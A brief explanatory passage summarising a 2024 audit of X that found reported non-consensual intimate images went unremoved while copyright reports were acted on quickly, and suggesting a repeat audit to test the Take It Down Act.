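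*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* describes a 2024 audit of X that supports the comparison with copyrighted music in Boston University's question. When researchers reported intimate images as non-consensual, X removed none of them within three weeks, but when they reported images as copyright violations, X removed them quickly. Platforms had long had a strong legal reason to act on copyright complaints, and the Take It Down Act now gives them one for intimate images. Repeating the audit would be a simple way to test whether the Act works.
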